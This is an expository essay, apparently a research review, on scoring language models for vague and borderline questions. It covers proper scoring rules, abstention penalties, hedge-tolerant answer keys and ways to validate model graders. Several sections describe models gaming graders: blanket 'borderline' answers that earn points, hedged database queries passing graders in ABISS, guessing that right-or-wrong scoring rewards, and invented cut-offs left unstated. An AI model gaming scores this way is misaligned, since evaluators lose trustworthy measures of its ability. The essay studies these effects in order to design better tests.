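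For example, she might pick a point at random along the reported range and apply the Brier score to that number. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 to 0.8 but reports 0.7 can then expect to do worse by 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, than if he reported the full range. This assumes that he judges each choice by applying the same weighting to his own range. Such a small advantage is a weak incentive for a model in training, where random variation between answers could easily hide it. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for later work. Their method also needs an outcome, which a vague question doesn't have unless the grader draws a cut-off at random.

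*Vagueness and imprecise credence* suggests treating "credence", the philosophers' term for degree of confidence, as a vague word instead of representing confidence as a range. A model with no exact degree of confidence would then be like a man who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A grader who accepts this could let a model state any number that fits its behaviour reasonably well, but would need a way to determine which numbers fit.

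### Whether models match the spread of human answers

If a developer sets degrees by the share of people who say "yes", a model's numbers should follow the spread of human answers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories, such as amusement, annoyance or neutral. Four language models each labelled every comment 40 times, at settings that made their answers more or less varied. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each label.

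They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They also used a rank correlation to check whether the models' answers varied more on comments where people's labels varied more. It is 1 if ranking the comments by how much the models' answers varied gives the same order as ranking them by how much people's labels varied.

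| Model | Divergence from human labels | Correlation of variability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on this kind of label | 0.30 | 0.47 |

RoBERTa is a much older and smaller model, but it was trained on labels from the same dataset. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training on such labels closes the gap and that using a larger model does not. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because the other four models are all small by 2026 standards.

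Much of the gap also has little to do with disagreement. On comments where everyone chose the same label, RoBERTa's divergence was 0.10, while the other models' ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. A developer who saw only the overall figures might think the models had failed to represent human doubt, when often they had just chosen a different label. The match was closest for emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude, and worst for ones a reader has to infer, such as realization.

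The human frequencies are also rough. Suppose a comment would split people 70 to 30 between two labels, but all five annotators happen to choose the same one. A model that gave 70% and 30% would have a divergence of 0.17 from their votes. Even a perfect model would therefore show some divergence.

Adjusting the models' frequencies afterwards helped a little. The best method used part of the data to fit a conversion from a model's rate for each emotion to the human rate. It reduced the divergence by 11 to 14% for three of the models but slightly increased it for Qwen3-8B, which had started closest to the human labels.

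These figures are frequencies of repeated answers, which could differ a lot from a model's stated confidence. A model might answer "yes" all 40 times when asked whether a man of 182 cm is tall, yet state 0.7 when asked what share of people would agree. People may also disagree about an emotion for reasons other than vagueness. A developer could test "tall" directly by asking a model about a series of exact heights, collecting both its repeated answers and its stated shares, and comparing each with the answers of at least 100 people per height.

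## Designs that punish vague answers and designs that reward them

Most benchmarks ask for an answer and mark it right or wrong, rather than asking for a degree or a probability, and a model that replies "He's a borderline case" usually earns nothing. To discourage bluffing, researchers have proposed other ways of scoring questions with unknown answers, and some of these methods also work for vague questions.

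### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because tests reward them for it. If a correct answer earns 1 and both an error and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

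Like Wei and colleagues, they would penalise errors, but they would also state the rule in the question. An error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold, and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle figure as 2.) For the man whose record the clinic lost, "yes" has a 0.7 probability of being right. It is worth 0.4 on average at t = 0.5 and −0.2 at t = 0.75, so a model should answer under the lower threshold and abstain under the higher one.

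*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a variant of the rule that multiplies every score by 1 − t, which doesn't affect how models rank at a given threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) includes another variant, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the probability of being correct is above 0.7, so for the man with the lost record, "yes" and "I don't know" have the same expected score.

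In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule changes the effect of a simple precaution, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They used SimpleQA and four leading models of the time. Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the precaution raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering.

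### Whether the argument carries over to vague questions

Critics of right-or-wrong grading complain that it rewards guessing over saying "I don't know", and the complaint applies to vague questions too. If "He's a borderline case" always earns 0, a guess with any chance of matching the answer key has a higher expected score.

The remedy fits less well here, because it depends on the probability that an answer is right. A model given a man's height of 182 cm and asked whether he is tall can be uncertain which answer the key stores, but this is different from uncertainty about which answer is right. Suppose the key stores the majority's answer and the model correctly estimates that about 70% of people would answer "yes". The key then almost certainly stores "yes", so the model should answer "yes" even at a confidence threshold of t = 0.9. If the key instead stores the answer of one annotator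 picked at random, "yes" has a 0.7 chance of matching it, so at t = 0.75 the model should answer "I don't know". Neither key gives the model a reason to answer that the man is a borderline case, even though it can identify him as one.

Answering twice as a precaution would also work badly. If a model answers "yes" about the 182 cm man 70% of the time, two independent answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The model would then answer "I don't know" in those cases and give a flat "yes" or "no" in the rest.

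Kalai and his co-authors don't claim to have covered such questions. They divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and the 2026 paper does so "without adjudicating edge cases", such as a picture of both a dog and a cat in a test that asks which of the two it shows. They also call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", and mention hedging and omitting details as other ways to signal uncertainty. But their framework allows a question to have more than one valid response, so a test writer can list "He's a borderline case" as a correct answer where it is one and still penalize errors.

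Such a test would probably have to mention the borderline answer in its instructions, and the wording of instructions can affect models more than the scoring does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with Kalai's rule. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate but lowered it by 0.8 points. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. Still, if a prompt offers "borderline" as an option and a model starts using it often, the grader should check whether it uses it on the right questions.

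### How current tests treat hedges

In SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues allow a reply to mention several candidates as long as it finally commits to one, which the grader then marks. "I think it's either A or B" counts as not attempted. This rule stops models from getting credit by listing several guesses. If such a test asked whether the man of 182 cm is tall, with "yes" as the correct answer, "It's a close call, but I'd say he's tall" would be correct, while "Some people would call him tall and others wouldn't" would count as not attempted.

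A vague reply to an exact question also gets no credit. One item asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department, and the answer key lists seven. Haas and colleagues quote a reply that he has been there "for a very long time", which is true but doesn't answer the question because it gives no number.

Haas and colleagues chose the accepted range for each numerical answer mainly by the size and kind of number. Of about 200 such answers, 44% must match exactly, mostly because they are small counts. Another 42% have a margin of about 1%, and 6% have one of about 5%. A model doesn't get credit for adding a margin of its own. In the grading instructions, the accepted range for a paper's number of citations is 118,000 to 122,000. The reply "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the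 answer key. A model can therefore avoid being marked incorrect by adding "around" to an uncertain number.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia and never counted a hedged answer as correct. A check for hedged answers that contained the right fact found that at most 0.21% of the facts labelled unknown to a model could change label. The rule does little harm on these questions because they have definite answers, but on a question about a borderline case, where the best answer is a hedged one, it would always mark that answer wrong.

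Test writers can also delete unclear questions. Haas and colleagues removed non-numerical questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, reducing the test from 1,218 questions to 1,117. This is easy and sensible for a test of factual knowledge. But a developer who relies only on such tests won't find out how a model handles unclear questions, and a model that handles them well gets no credit.

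### Keys with several levels of detail

A less detailed answer is often a good response to uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. An answer key that lists a single date gives the second answer no credit, even if it is true.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) introduced GRANOLA answer keys, which list acceptable answers from most to least specific. A language model writes less specific versions of the stored answer and is instructed to stop before they become trivial. For example, "a writer" is a true but trivial answer to "Who wrote this book?", since anyone could give it without having heard of the book.

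The birthplace of the skateboarder Tony Hawk could have three entries: San Diego, California and the United States. Suppose a grader gives less credit for coarser answers, and a model is unsure of the city:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Credit if right | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| California | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| The United States | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

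The model does best by answering "California". If it were 60% sure of San Diego, it should name the city.

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster described this choice in 1995 as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarser answer is more likely to be true but gives the listener less information. They found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that just misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it. In a key that lists levels of detail, the credits set the balance between accuracy and informativeness, as 0.6 and 0.3 do here. If the credit for "California" were 0.5, the model in the example would do better to guess the city.

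*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rates how coarse a text is, from 0 to 100, without an answer key. The program places each word or phrase in a space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out, and compares it with 999 reference concepts. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, the same sentence with "California" scores 40, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. Given two answers to the same GRANOLA question, the program ordered them correctly by coarseness 89% of the time. A developer could use it to test whether a model becomes less specific when it is unsure. But it measures only coarseness, so a false answer gets the same score as a true one at the same level of detail.

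Ellinger and colleagues also report that models tested on GRANOLA questions tended to answer in too much detail and were often wrong as a result. Right-or-wrong grading would encourage that habit, because it gives no credit for a safer, less detailed answer.

All this concerns generality more than vagueness. California covers more than San Diego, but it has exact borders. The same idea works for vague questions if the levels differ in how precisely they place a boundary. For "From what height is a man tall?", the levels might be "180 cm", "around 180 cm" and "somewhere between 170 and 190 cm".

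### Scoring a range

A grader who accepts ranges has to penalize width, or models will give enormous ranges. A standard interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, adds the width of the range to a penalty proportional to how far the right value falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

The question "From what height is a man tall?" has no single right answer, but the grader can score an answer given as a range against each of the ten cut-offs from 176 to 185 cm and average the scores. The table shows the average scores under a small and a large penalty for each centimetre by which the range misses a cut-off.

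| Answer | Penalty of 4 per cm | Penalty of 20 per cm |
|---|---|---|
| "180 cm" | 10 | 50 |
| "178 to 183 cm" | 7.4 | 17 |
| "176 to 185 cm" | 9 | 9 |
| "150 to 200 cm" | 50 | 50 |

The small penalty favours a range that covers the middle of the cut-offs, and the large one favours a range that covers them all. With a penalty below 3.6 per centimetre, even "180 cm" would score better than the full range. A test writer who wants models to report the whole unclear zone therefore has to penalise misses heavily.

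Even the best range scores well above zero, and no further knowledge could lower that score. The Brier score averaged over cut-offs had the same fault. If the grader is confident of the zone's limits, a simpler method is to store them and measure how far each end of the model's range is from the corresponding limit. The answer "176 to 185 cm" then has no error.

### What "around 20" can convey

An exact range treats every value inside it alike. Égré and several colleagues have argued that "around 20" can therefore convey more than any phrase of the form "between x and y".

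Suppose someone says around 20 people came to a party, and the listener doesn't know how much leeway "around" allows. If 20 came, the statement is true whatever the leeway, but if 29 came, it is true only if the leeway is at least nine. So the listener should think numbers closer to 20 are more likely, even though the speaker never mentioned probabilities.

To put figures on this, suppose the leeway could be any whole number from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and the listener had no prior idea of the number of guests. A turnout of 20 fits all eleven leeways, 25 fits six of them and 30 fits only one. Dividing by the total for all the numbers from 10 to 30, which is 121, gives the listener's probabilities:

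| Number of guests | After "between 10 and 30" | After "around 20" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| 25 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Any number from 15 to 25 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

A speaker who glanced around the room and thinks 20 is the most likely number can convey this by saying "around 20". If she says "between 10 and 30", the listener doesn't learn which number she thinks is most likely. She could say "between 15 and 25", but she may not want to rule out 14 and 26.

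A grader could reward "around" by converting it into probabilities like these and applying a proper scoring rule. "Around 20" would then score better than "between 10 and 30" whenever the true number was from 15 to 25, and worse otherwise. People probably differ on how much leeway "around" allows, so someone would have to decide. But a rough conversion would be fairer than treating "around 20" as an abstention when the right answer is 21.

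### Sets of answers

A model can also hedge by giving more than one verdict. For a man whose height, 185 cm, is at the edge of the borderline range, it might answer "tall or borderline". A simple rule divides the credit by the number of verdicts, so a pair that contains the right one gets 0.5. If the two are equally likely, a model scores as much on average by picking one at random, so the rule doesn't reward caution. A developer who wants to reward caution can give such a pair 0.65 instead. The model then scores higher on average by giving both verdicts when it is sure that one of them is right but less than 65% sure of either.

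The pair "tall or not tall" suggests that one of the two is right and the model can't tell which, so it suits the man whose height is unknown because the clinic lost his record. "Borderline" means something different, and a grader who treats the pair as a borderline answer would credit a model for not knowing a man's height.

### Four models on 100 questions

How much the choice of rule matters is easiest to see on a whole test. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Seventy have clear answers, 20 are about borderline cases, and 10 have definite answers that none of the models know. Four models take it:

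- The committer always answers yes or no. It is right on the 70 clear questions, agrees with the majority of people on 14 of the borderline ones, and guesses 5 of the unknown answers correctly.
- The discriminating model is right on the clear questions, says "borderline" to the 20 borderline ones and "I don't know" to the 10 unknown ones.
- The abstainer is right on the clear questions and says "I don't know" to the other 30.
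- The blanket model says "borderline" to everything.

Most rules in the table score borderline questions against the majority's answer and treat "borderline" as an abstention. The three-way key instead counts "borderline" as the right answer to those questions. It gives 1 point for the right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for anything else.

| Rule | Committer | Discriminating model | Abstainer | Blanket model |
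|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 89 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| SimpleQA's combined score | 89 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Kalai's rule, t = 0.5 | 78 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Kalai's rule, t = 0.75 | 56 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| I-CALM's scheme | 78 | 82 | 82 | 40 |
| Three-way key | 50 | 90 | 70 | −60 |

Right-or-wrong grading scores the committer far above the discriminating model, although the committer has no more knowledge. SimpleQA's combined score narrows the gap but keeps the committer ahead. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Kalai's rule puts the discriminating model ahead only if the penalty for an error is above 1.73 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.63.

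Even then, Kalai's rule doesn't distinguish the discriminating model from the abstainer. Only the three-way key gives credit for telling borderline questions from merely hard ones. The result at t = 0.75 also depends on the grader treating "borderline" as an abstention. If the grader treats it as contradicting "yes", the discriminating model loses 3 points on each of 20 questions and falls from 70 to 10, well below the committer.

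Deleting the borderline questions leaves 80 questions. At t = 0.75, the committer scores 60 on these and the discriminating model scores 70. The order is the same, but the test now measures only how the models handle unknown answers.

The three-way key applies the strict policy, under which a plain "yes" to a borderline question is a mistake. Someone who agrees with Wright that such a verdict is permissible could give it 0 instead of −1, which raises the committer's score to 70. If either verdict earns full marks, as "borderline" does, the committer and the discriminating model both score 90. Ranking the discriminating model higher therefore depends on the belief that users are better off knowing that a case is borderline.

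### Gaming by vagueness

A rule that rewards vague answers encourages models to give them everywhere. In the comparison, the blanket model earns 40 points under I-CALM's scheme without knowing anything, provided the grader accepts "borderline" as a form of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe their rule to models in a similar form, with t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, the blanket model would get 75 points, compared with 89 for the committer and 92.5 for the discriminating model. The ranking is the same as with penalties, but a reader who doesn't know that a model can get 75 by always abstaining could mistake 75 for a respectable score.

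The three-way key prevents this as long as the test has enough clear questions. The blanket model gains a point on each borderline question and loses one on each clear one, so it scores zero when half the questions are borderline and gets full marks when all of them are. Test writers should mix clear and borderline questions about the same word, such as "tall" for heights of 150, 182 and 200 cm, so that a model can't work out the answer from the topic.

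Evaluators can also combine the three-way key with Kalai's penalty. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, saying "borderline" has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure that the case is borderline. The discriminating model still scores 90 points, while the committer drops to 0 and the blanket model to −220.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models turn questions into database queries, provides evidence on how often hedged answers pass. Many of its questions are ambiguous, and each reading is what a different simulated user means. The grader ignores extra columns in a result, so a query that returns the columns for both readings can pass whichever user is asking. For example, if a university database has a personal and an institutional email address for each student, a model asked for students' email addresses can return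 both.

Across all ambiguous questions, such hedges made up 4.7% of the answers marked correct. On questions where two columns had similar names or meanings, the share was 29.9%, and the hedges affected the ranking of the ten models. Qwen3.5 was second on these questions in one setting but eighth when hedges counted as wrong. In every other category, including vague words, hedges were at most 0.8% of correct answers. Hedging this way rarely works for a request such as "List recent courses", because a different cut-off for "recent" usually changes which courses are on the list, and adding columns doesn't help. These figures are therefore little evidence of how often a grader would accept "borderline" when it shouldn't.

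Another check in the same study is closer to the blanket model. Sullutrone and colleagues gave the graders the same reply to every question the database couldn't answer, a sentence saying that the database lacks the information needed. This reply passed about 97% of the time when the question had nothing to do with the database, but at most 9.2% of the time when the database lacked a particular table, column or link. In those cases, the graders required the reply to say what was missing. A grader of borderline answers could likewise require a reason. "He's a few centimetres above average, and people differ on whether that's enough" fits a man of 182 cm, but a model couldn't reuse it for every question.

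### The cost of labelling borderline questions

Before writing a three-way key, someone has to decide which questions are borderline. In the earlier example of a test with 20 borderline questions out of 100, five votes on each question left about 35 without a unanimous answer. Bringing those 35 up to 20 votes each adds 525 votes to the original 500, which roughly doubles the cost of labeling.

The roughly three borderline questions with unanimous votes would still be classed as clear. If the key gives the majority's answer for those three, the discriminating model drops 6 points to 84, and the committer gains at most 6, which would bring it to 56. Each such error narrows the gap by up to 4 points, so the two models would tie only if the key mislabelled at least ten of the 20 borderline questions. A fairly rough key can therefore separate models that differ this much, but not models that differ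 by a few points.

Language models can write and label questions more cheaply than people. Sullutrone and colleagues generated 5,855 questions for about $350, or six cents each, after discarding more than 60% of the candidates. Two experts checked 130 of the questions and agreed with the assigned category for 91%, but found both readings of an ambiguous question natural in only 84% of cases. Developers should spend some of the savings on human checks, especially of borderline cases, where models may share blind spots.

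### When the user has to act

"He's a borderline case" may be the best answer to whether a man of 182 cm is tall, but some users need a decision. Suppose a tailor stocks trousers in regular and tall lengths and has to send this man one pair today. The tall pair is the better choice because she can shorten trousers that are too long but can't lengthen ones that are too short. She can choose correctly without deciding whether he is tall. In such a case, a grader can mark a recommendation right or wrong even if "tall" has no exact boundary.

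A model can say that a case is borderline and still decide it. I-CALM's prompt asks a model that says "I don't know" to give its best guess as well. A test of vague questions could use the same format, with one mark for saying that the case is borderline and another for the choice. The answer "He's on the borderline, but send the tall pair" would earn both marks.

Even right-or-wrong grading can give credit for this kind of reply if the grader follows Haas and colleagues in accepting hedges that end in a commitment. If the discriminating model added a verdict to each of its 20 borderline answers and matched the majority on 14, its score would rise from 70 to 84. If it also gave a best guess on the unknown questions, its score would reach 89, the same as the committer's. Mentioning the uncertainty wouldn't change the score, so using the score as a training reward would give the model no incentive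 to keep mentioning it.

Asking the user what they mean is often best, because they usually know. The two readings of "List recent courses", for example, can differ by a whole year. In ABISS, models that were told what kind of ambiguity a question contained answered 20% of ambiguous questions correctly on one dataset when they had to respond at once. They answered 65% correctly when they could ask the user first, and 72% when they were told the intended meaning in advance. Asking helped partly because models that couldn't ask often declined to answer. Without being told about the ambiguity, models failed to notice it in about half of the ambiguous questions, though they usually noticed it when the question contained vague words.

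Sullutrone and colleagues also show what can go wrong when a model chooses a cut-off without stating it. Some questions depended on a definition that the database didn't contain, such as what counts as a "gold badge". When models answered these anyway, 64% of their queries contained a number that was in neither the question nor the background information, such as a reputation of at least 1,000. Most of the queries returned results, so the user saw a plausible list and no sign that the model had invented the cut-off. Stating the cut-off is even more important for a word like "recent", which has no official definition to look up, as "gold badge" presumably does. A grader can require a sentence such as "I've counted courses from the past two years" without deciding whether two years is right.

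## Model graders and rubrics with vague criteria

Rubrics, the lists of scoring criteria that graders follow, can also contain vague words. "Helpful", "toxic" and "harmful" have borderline cases just as "tall" does. Graders can therefore disagree about a reply even when the question is exact. If a user asks for the boiling point of water and the model adds two paragraphs about altitude, graders may agree on every fact but disagree about whether the reply is "concise".

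Developers often use model graders to apply vague criteria. To check a model grader, they usually collect several human ratings for each item in a sample, take the majority verdict, and count how often the model agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this procedure can lead developers to pick the wrong grader when an item has more than one reasonable rating. The paper's term "rating indeterminacy" covers both ambiguity and vagueness.

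### What a forced choice leaves out

Most rating tasks make people choose exactly one option. Someone who thinks a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic has to pick one, and her vote then looks the same as a vote from someone who thinks only that answer is right. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a rater can then answer "only yes", "only no" or "yes or no".

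Suppose two groups of 100 people rate the same comment. In group B, raters who accept both options usually give the comment's author the benefit of the doubt, so only a quarter of them vote "toxic".

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 30 | 20 |
| Accept both | 0 | 40 |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 70 | 40 |
| Vote "toxic" if they must choose | 30 | 30 |
| Accept "toxic", alone or with the other option | 30 | 60 |

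Both groups vote 30 to 70 against "toxic", but most of group B would accept "toxic". A platform that hides a comment when at least half of its raters accept "toxic" would hide this one after asking group B and keep it after asking group A. If it collected only votes, it couldn't tell the groups apart. In the same way, seven out of ten annotators may label a 182 cm man "tall" because they think "not tall" is wrong, or because they would accept either answer and happened to pick "tall".

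### Views, slips and habits

Guerdan and colleagues break a vote down into three parts. A rater has a real view, which is the set of options she would accept after careful thought. She may slip and report a different set. If she has to choose one option, she then picks from her set by some habit, such as preferring the milder answer. For each item,

votes = F × E × views.

Here "views" lists the share of raters who hold each set, E contains the probabilities of mistakenly switching from one set to another, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given set.

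If nobody slips, the share who vote "toxic" is a + b × f, where a is the share who accept only "toxic", b is the share who accept both options, and f is the chance that someone who accepts both votes "toxic". This is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 for group A and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3 for group B, so the vote share alone can't determine a, b and f. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without slips, people's views can be recovered from votes only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every rater accepts exactly one option. A developer who collects only votes on a vague criterion can't recover the missing information later.

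How people choose an answer when they are unsure can matter more than their slips. If everyone in group A clicks the wrong option 5% of the time, the vote for "toxic" rises from 30% to 32%. In group B, that vote could be anywhere from 20% to 60% depending on how people resolve their doubts, even if nobody changes their view. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that even a slip rate of 30% generally harmed the choice of grader less than these forced-choice habits did, because human slips affect the comparison with every grader. Slips did distort estimates of how much of the material was toxic.

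Raters who can choose "yes", "no" or both still have no suitable option if they think neither word fits, as many students did in the police line-up experiment. A rater who uses "toxic" strictly might want to reject both options for a borderline comment, while one who uses it loosely would accept both. A developer could add a "borderline" option so that both raters can give the same answer.

### How votes pick the wrong grader

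Forced choices are most misleading when people and models tend to pick opposite options in cases where they accept both. Suppose the platform's users are like group B, and the platform runs two model graders many times on the same comment. Grader X gives the same mix of option sets as group B, but when it accepts both options and has to choose, it picks "toxic" three times out of four. Grader Y gives the same mix as group A.

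| | Votes "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| People (group B) | 30% | 60% |
| Grader X | 50% | 60% |
| Grader Y | 30% | 30% |

A developer who compares votes will choose Y because it matches people's votes exactly. But with Y, the platform would keep a comment that most of its users would accept labeling as toxic. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that graders picked by the usual validation method performed as much as 31% worse than those picked using option sets.

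An early version of their paper has a smaller case study of five commercial models, using a dataset of online comments. The dataset contains only forced choices, and its "not toxic" ratings can't be separated from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how likely a person who gave this combined answer was to also accept "toxic". They compared each model's decisions to hide or keep comments with decisions based on the human option sets, using a threshold of one half. The table shows the share of decisions that matched for two of the models.

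| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority vote most often in every row, because the assumption doesn't change the votes. Sonnet was the best of the five models in the first three rows, but Mistral Small was the best in the last two. Guerdan and colleagues recommend scoring models by their squared distance from the shares of people who accept each option, but this didn't always work either. In the first row, Mistral Small scored best by this method but made the right decision only 6% of the time. The case study therefore supports collecting option sets more than it supports any particular formula.

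The assumed chance also strongly affects which decision counts as right. At 0.4, the platform should hide a comment that only 17% of people voted to call toxic, since 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.4 is just over 0.5. Nobody had asked these people whether they would accept both answers. A developer can replace the assumption with evidence by asking some raters for both a vote and an option set.

The number of raters matters too. In the simulations, a decision based on one rating per comment differed from the whole population's decision for 30% of comments. Collecting three ratings per comment instead of one improved the choice of grader more than allowing for forced-choice habits or changing the measure of agreement did. A developer with a single rating per item should probably start by collecting more ratings.

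### Four models sort rules into two kinds

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) studies the judgement, made before any grading, of whether a fixed procedure can check a requirement at all. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a bank's AI agent follows a rule to keep logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgement.

Four models from three companies labeled each of 832 requirements "decidable" or "judgment", under instructions that forbade hedging. On clear cases, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. All four models agreed on only 39% of these.

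OpenAI's GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 requirements decidable, while Meta's Llama 3.1 called 145 decidable. On 73 requirements from the rules of a working credit agent, however, GPT-4o called 62 decidable and Llama called 48. Rhodes thinks the agent's rules look mechanical because they name database fields. A rule about a field called "customer_consent_logged" seems to need only a lookup, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the lookup would only show what the agent recorded.

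All four models are old. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, which called requirements decidable even more often, but this doesn't show how today's leading models would do.

### A defect or proper humility

Rhodes calls the disagreement "a bug, not humility", and rejects the defence that many of these requirements are borderline, so firm agreement between the models would be suspicious. The evidence for a bug consists of four observations, some stronger than others.

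The weakest of the four arguments is that Rhodes expects a humble model to hedge, whereas these models gave firm and opposite answers. The instructions forbade hedging, so a firm answer shows only that the model followed them. A person in group B who accepts both options also has to cast a firm vote.

Rhodes also argues that if the models were merely unsure, none of them would lean consistently in one direction, but people with different cut-offs for a vague word do. If one speaker calls men tall from 178 cm and another from 184 cm, the first will say "tall" every time they disagree. GPT-4o and Llama fit this pattern on the regulatory texts, where Llama chose "decidable" for 39 of the 41 that GPT-4o did. The reversal on the credit agent's rules is harder to explain, because a speaker with the higher cut-off should keep it when judging a different group of men. The reversal suggests that the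 models were responding to the style of the rules, and it is probably the best evidence of a defect.

The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, which shows that they could do the task. Their agreement collapsed on borderline cases, as normally happens with vague words. McCloskey and Glucksberg found the same pattern when they asked students about chairs and bookends. Rhodes instead takes the collapse as further evidence of a bug, since a task that was simply hard should cause problems on clear cases too.

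The last argument is that a model with a principled boundary should give the same label when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Rhodes put fixed, neutral phrases around each requirement and counted how often a model contradicted itself:

| Model | Disputed requirements | Clear requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |

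The first two models were much less stable on disputed requirements, but Llama was less stable on clear ones. Sonnet did show a clear difference when another model paraphrased the requirements, and Rhodes says that the result depends on the model and the method. People also reverse their verdicts on borderline cases, so reversals don't prove that the model missed a correct label. They are still a fault in a grader, because the same answer could pass or fail depending on irrelevant words.

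The reference labels for the regulatory texts also came from a language model. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. The models again disagreed with each other (agreement was between 0.34 and 0.48), but this time all four erred mainly towards "judgment". Rhodes suggests this is because whole rules are less often decidable than single requirements.

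Rhodes concedes that some disputed requirements have no right label, but adds that nobody should rely on a single model's label even so. If there is a right label, no single model finds it reliably, and if there isn't, the model's firm answer means nothing. This argument is more convincing than the other four, and it holds even if the disagreement isn't a defect. To study the models' humility, a researcher could offer "borderline" as a third label and check whether models choose it for the requirements they disagree on.

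### Turning open concepts into single verdicts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticize model verdicts more broadly. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over meaning. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones.

Their strongest example is from Iowa, where a state law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023, one school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the Bible a classic borderline case under such a law, though they don't report what ChatGPT said about it. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", nobody at the school learns that the book is a borderline case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would prefer that the model briefly explain why the case is unclear.

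The example is effective because what children can borrow depends on a vague phrase, and nobody has to defend the decision. But a librarian still has to decide, so the model should add a recommendation to its explanation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably accept that. They concede that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes harm, for example by presenting a value judgement as a neutral fact. They also admit that people and institutions decide what words mean all the time. In their view, models differ because they do this at a huge scale, users tend to treat the output as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it.

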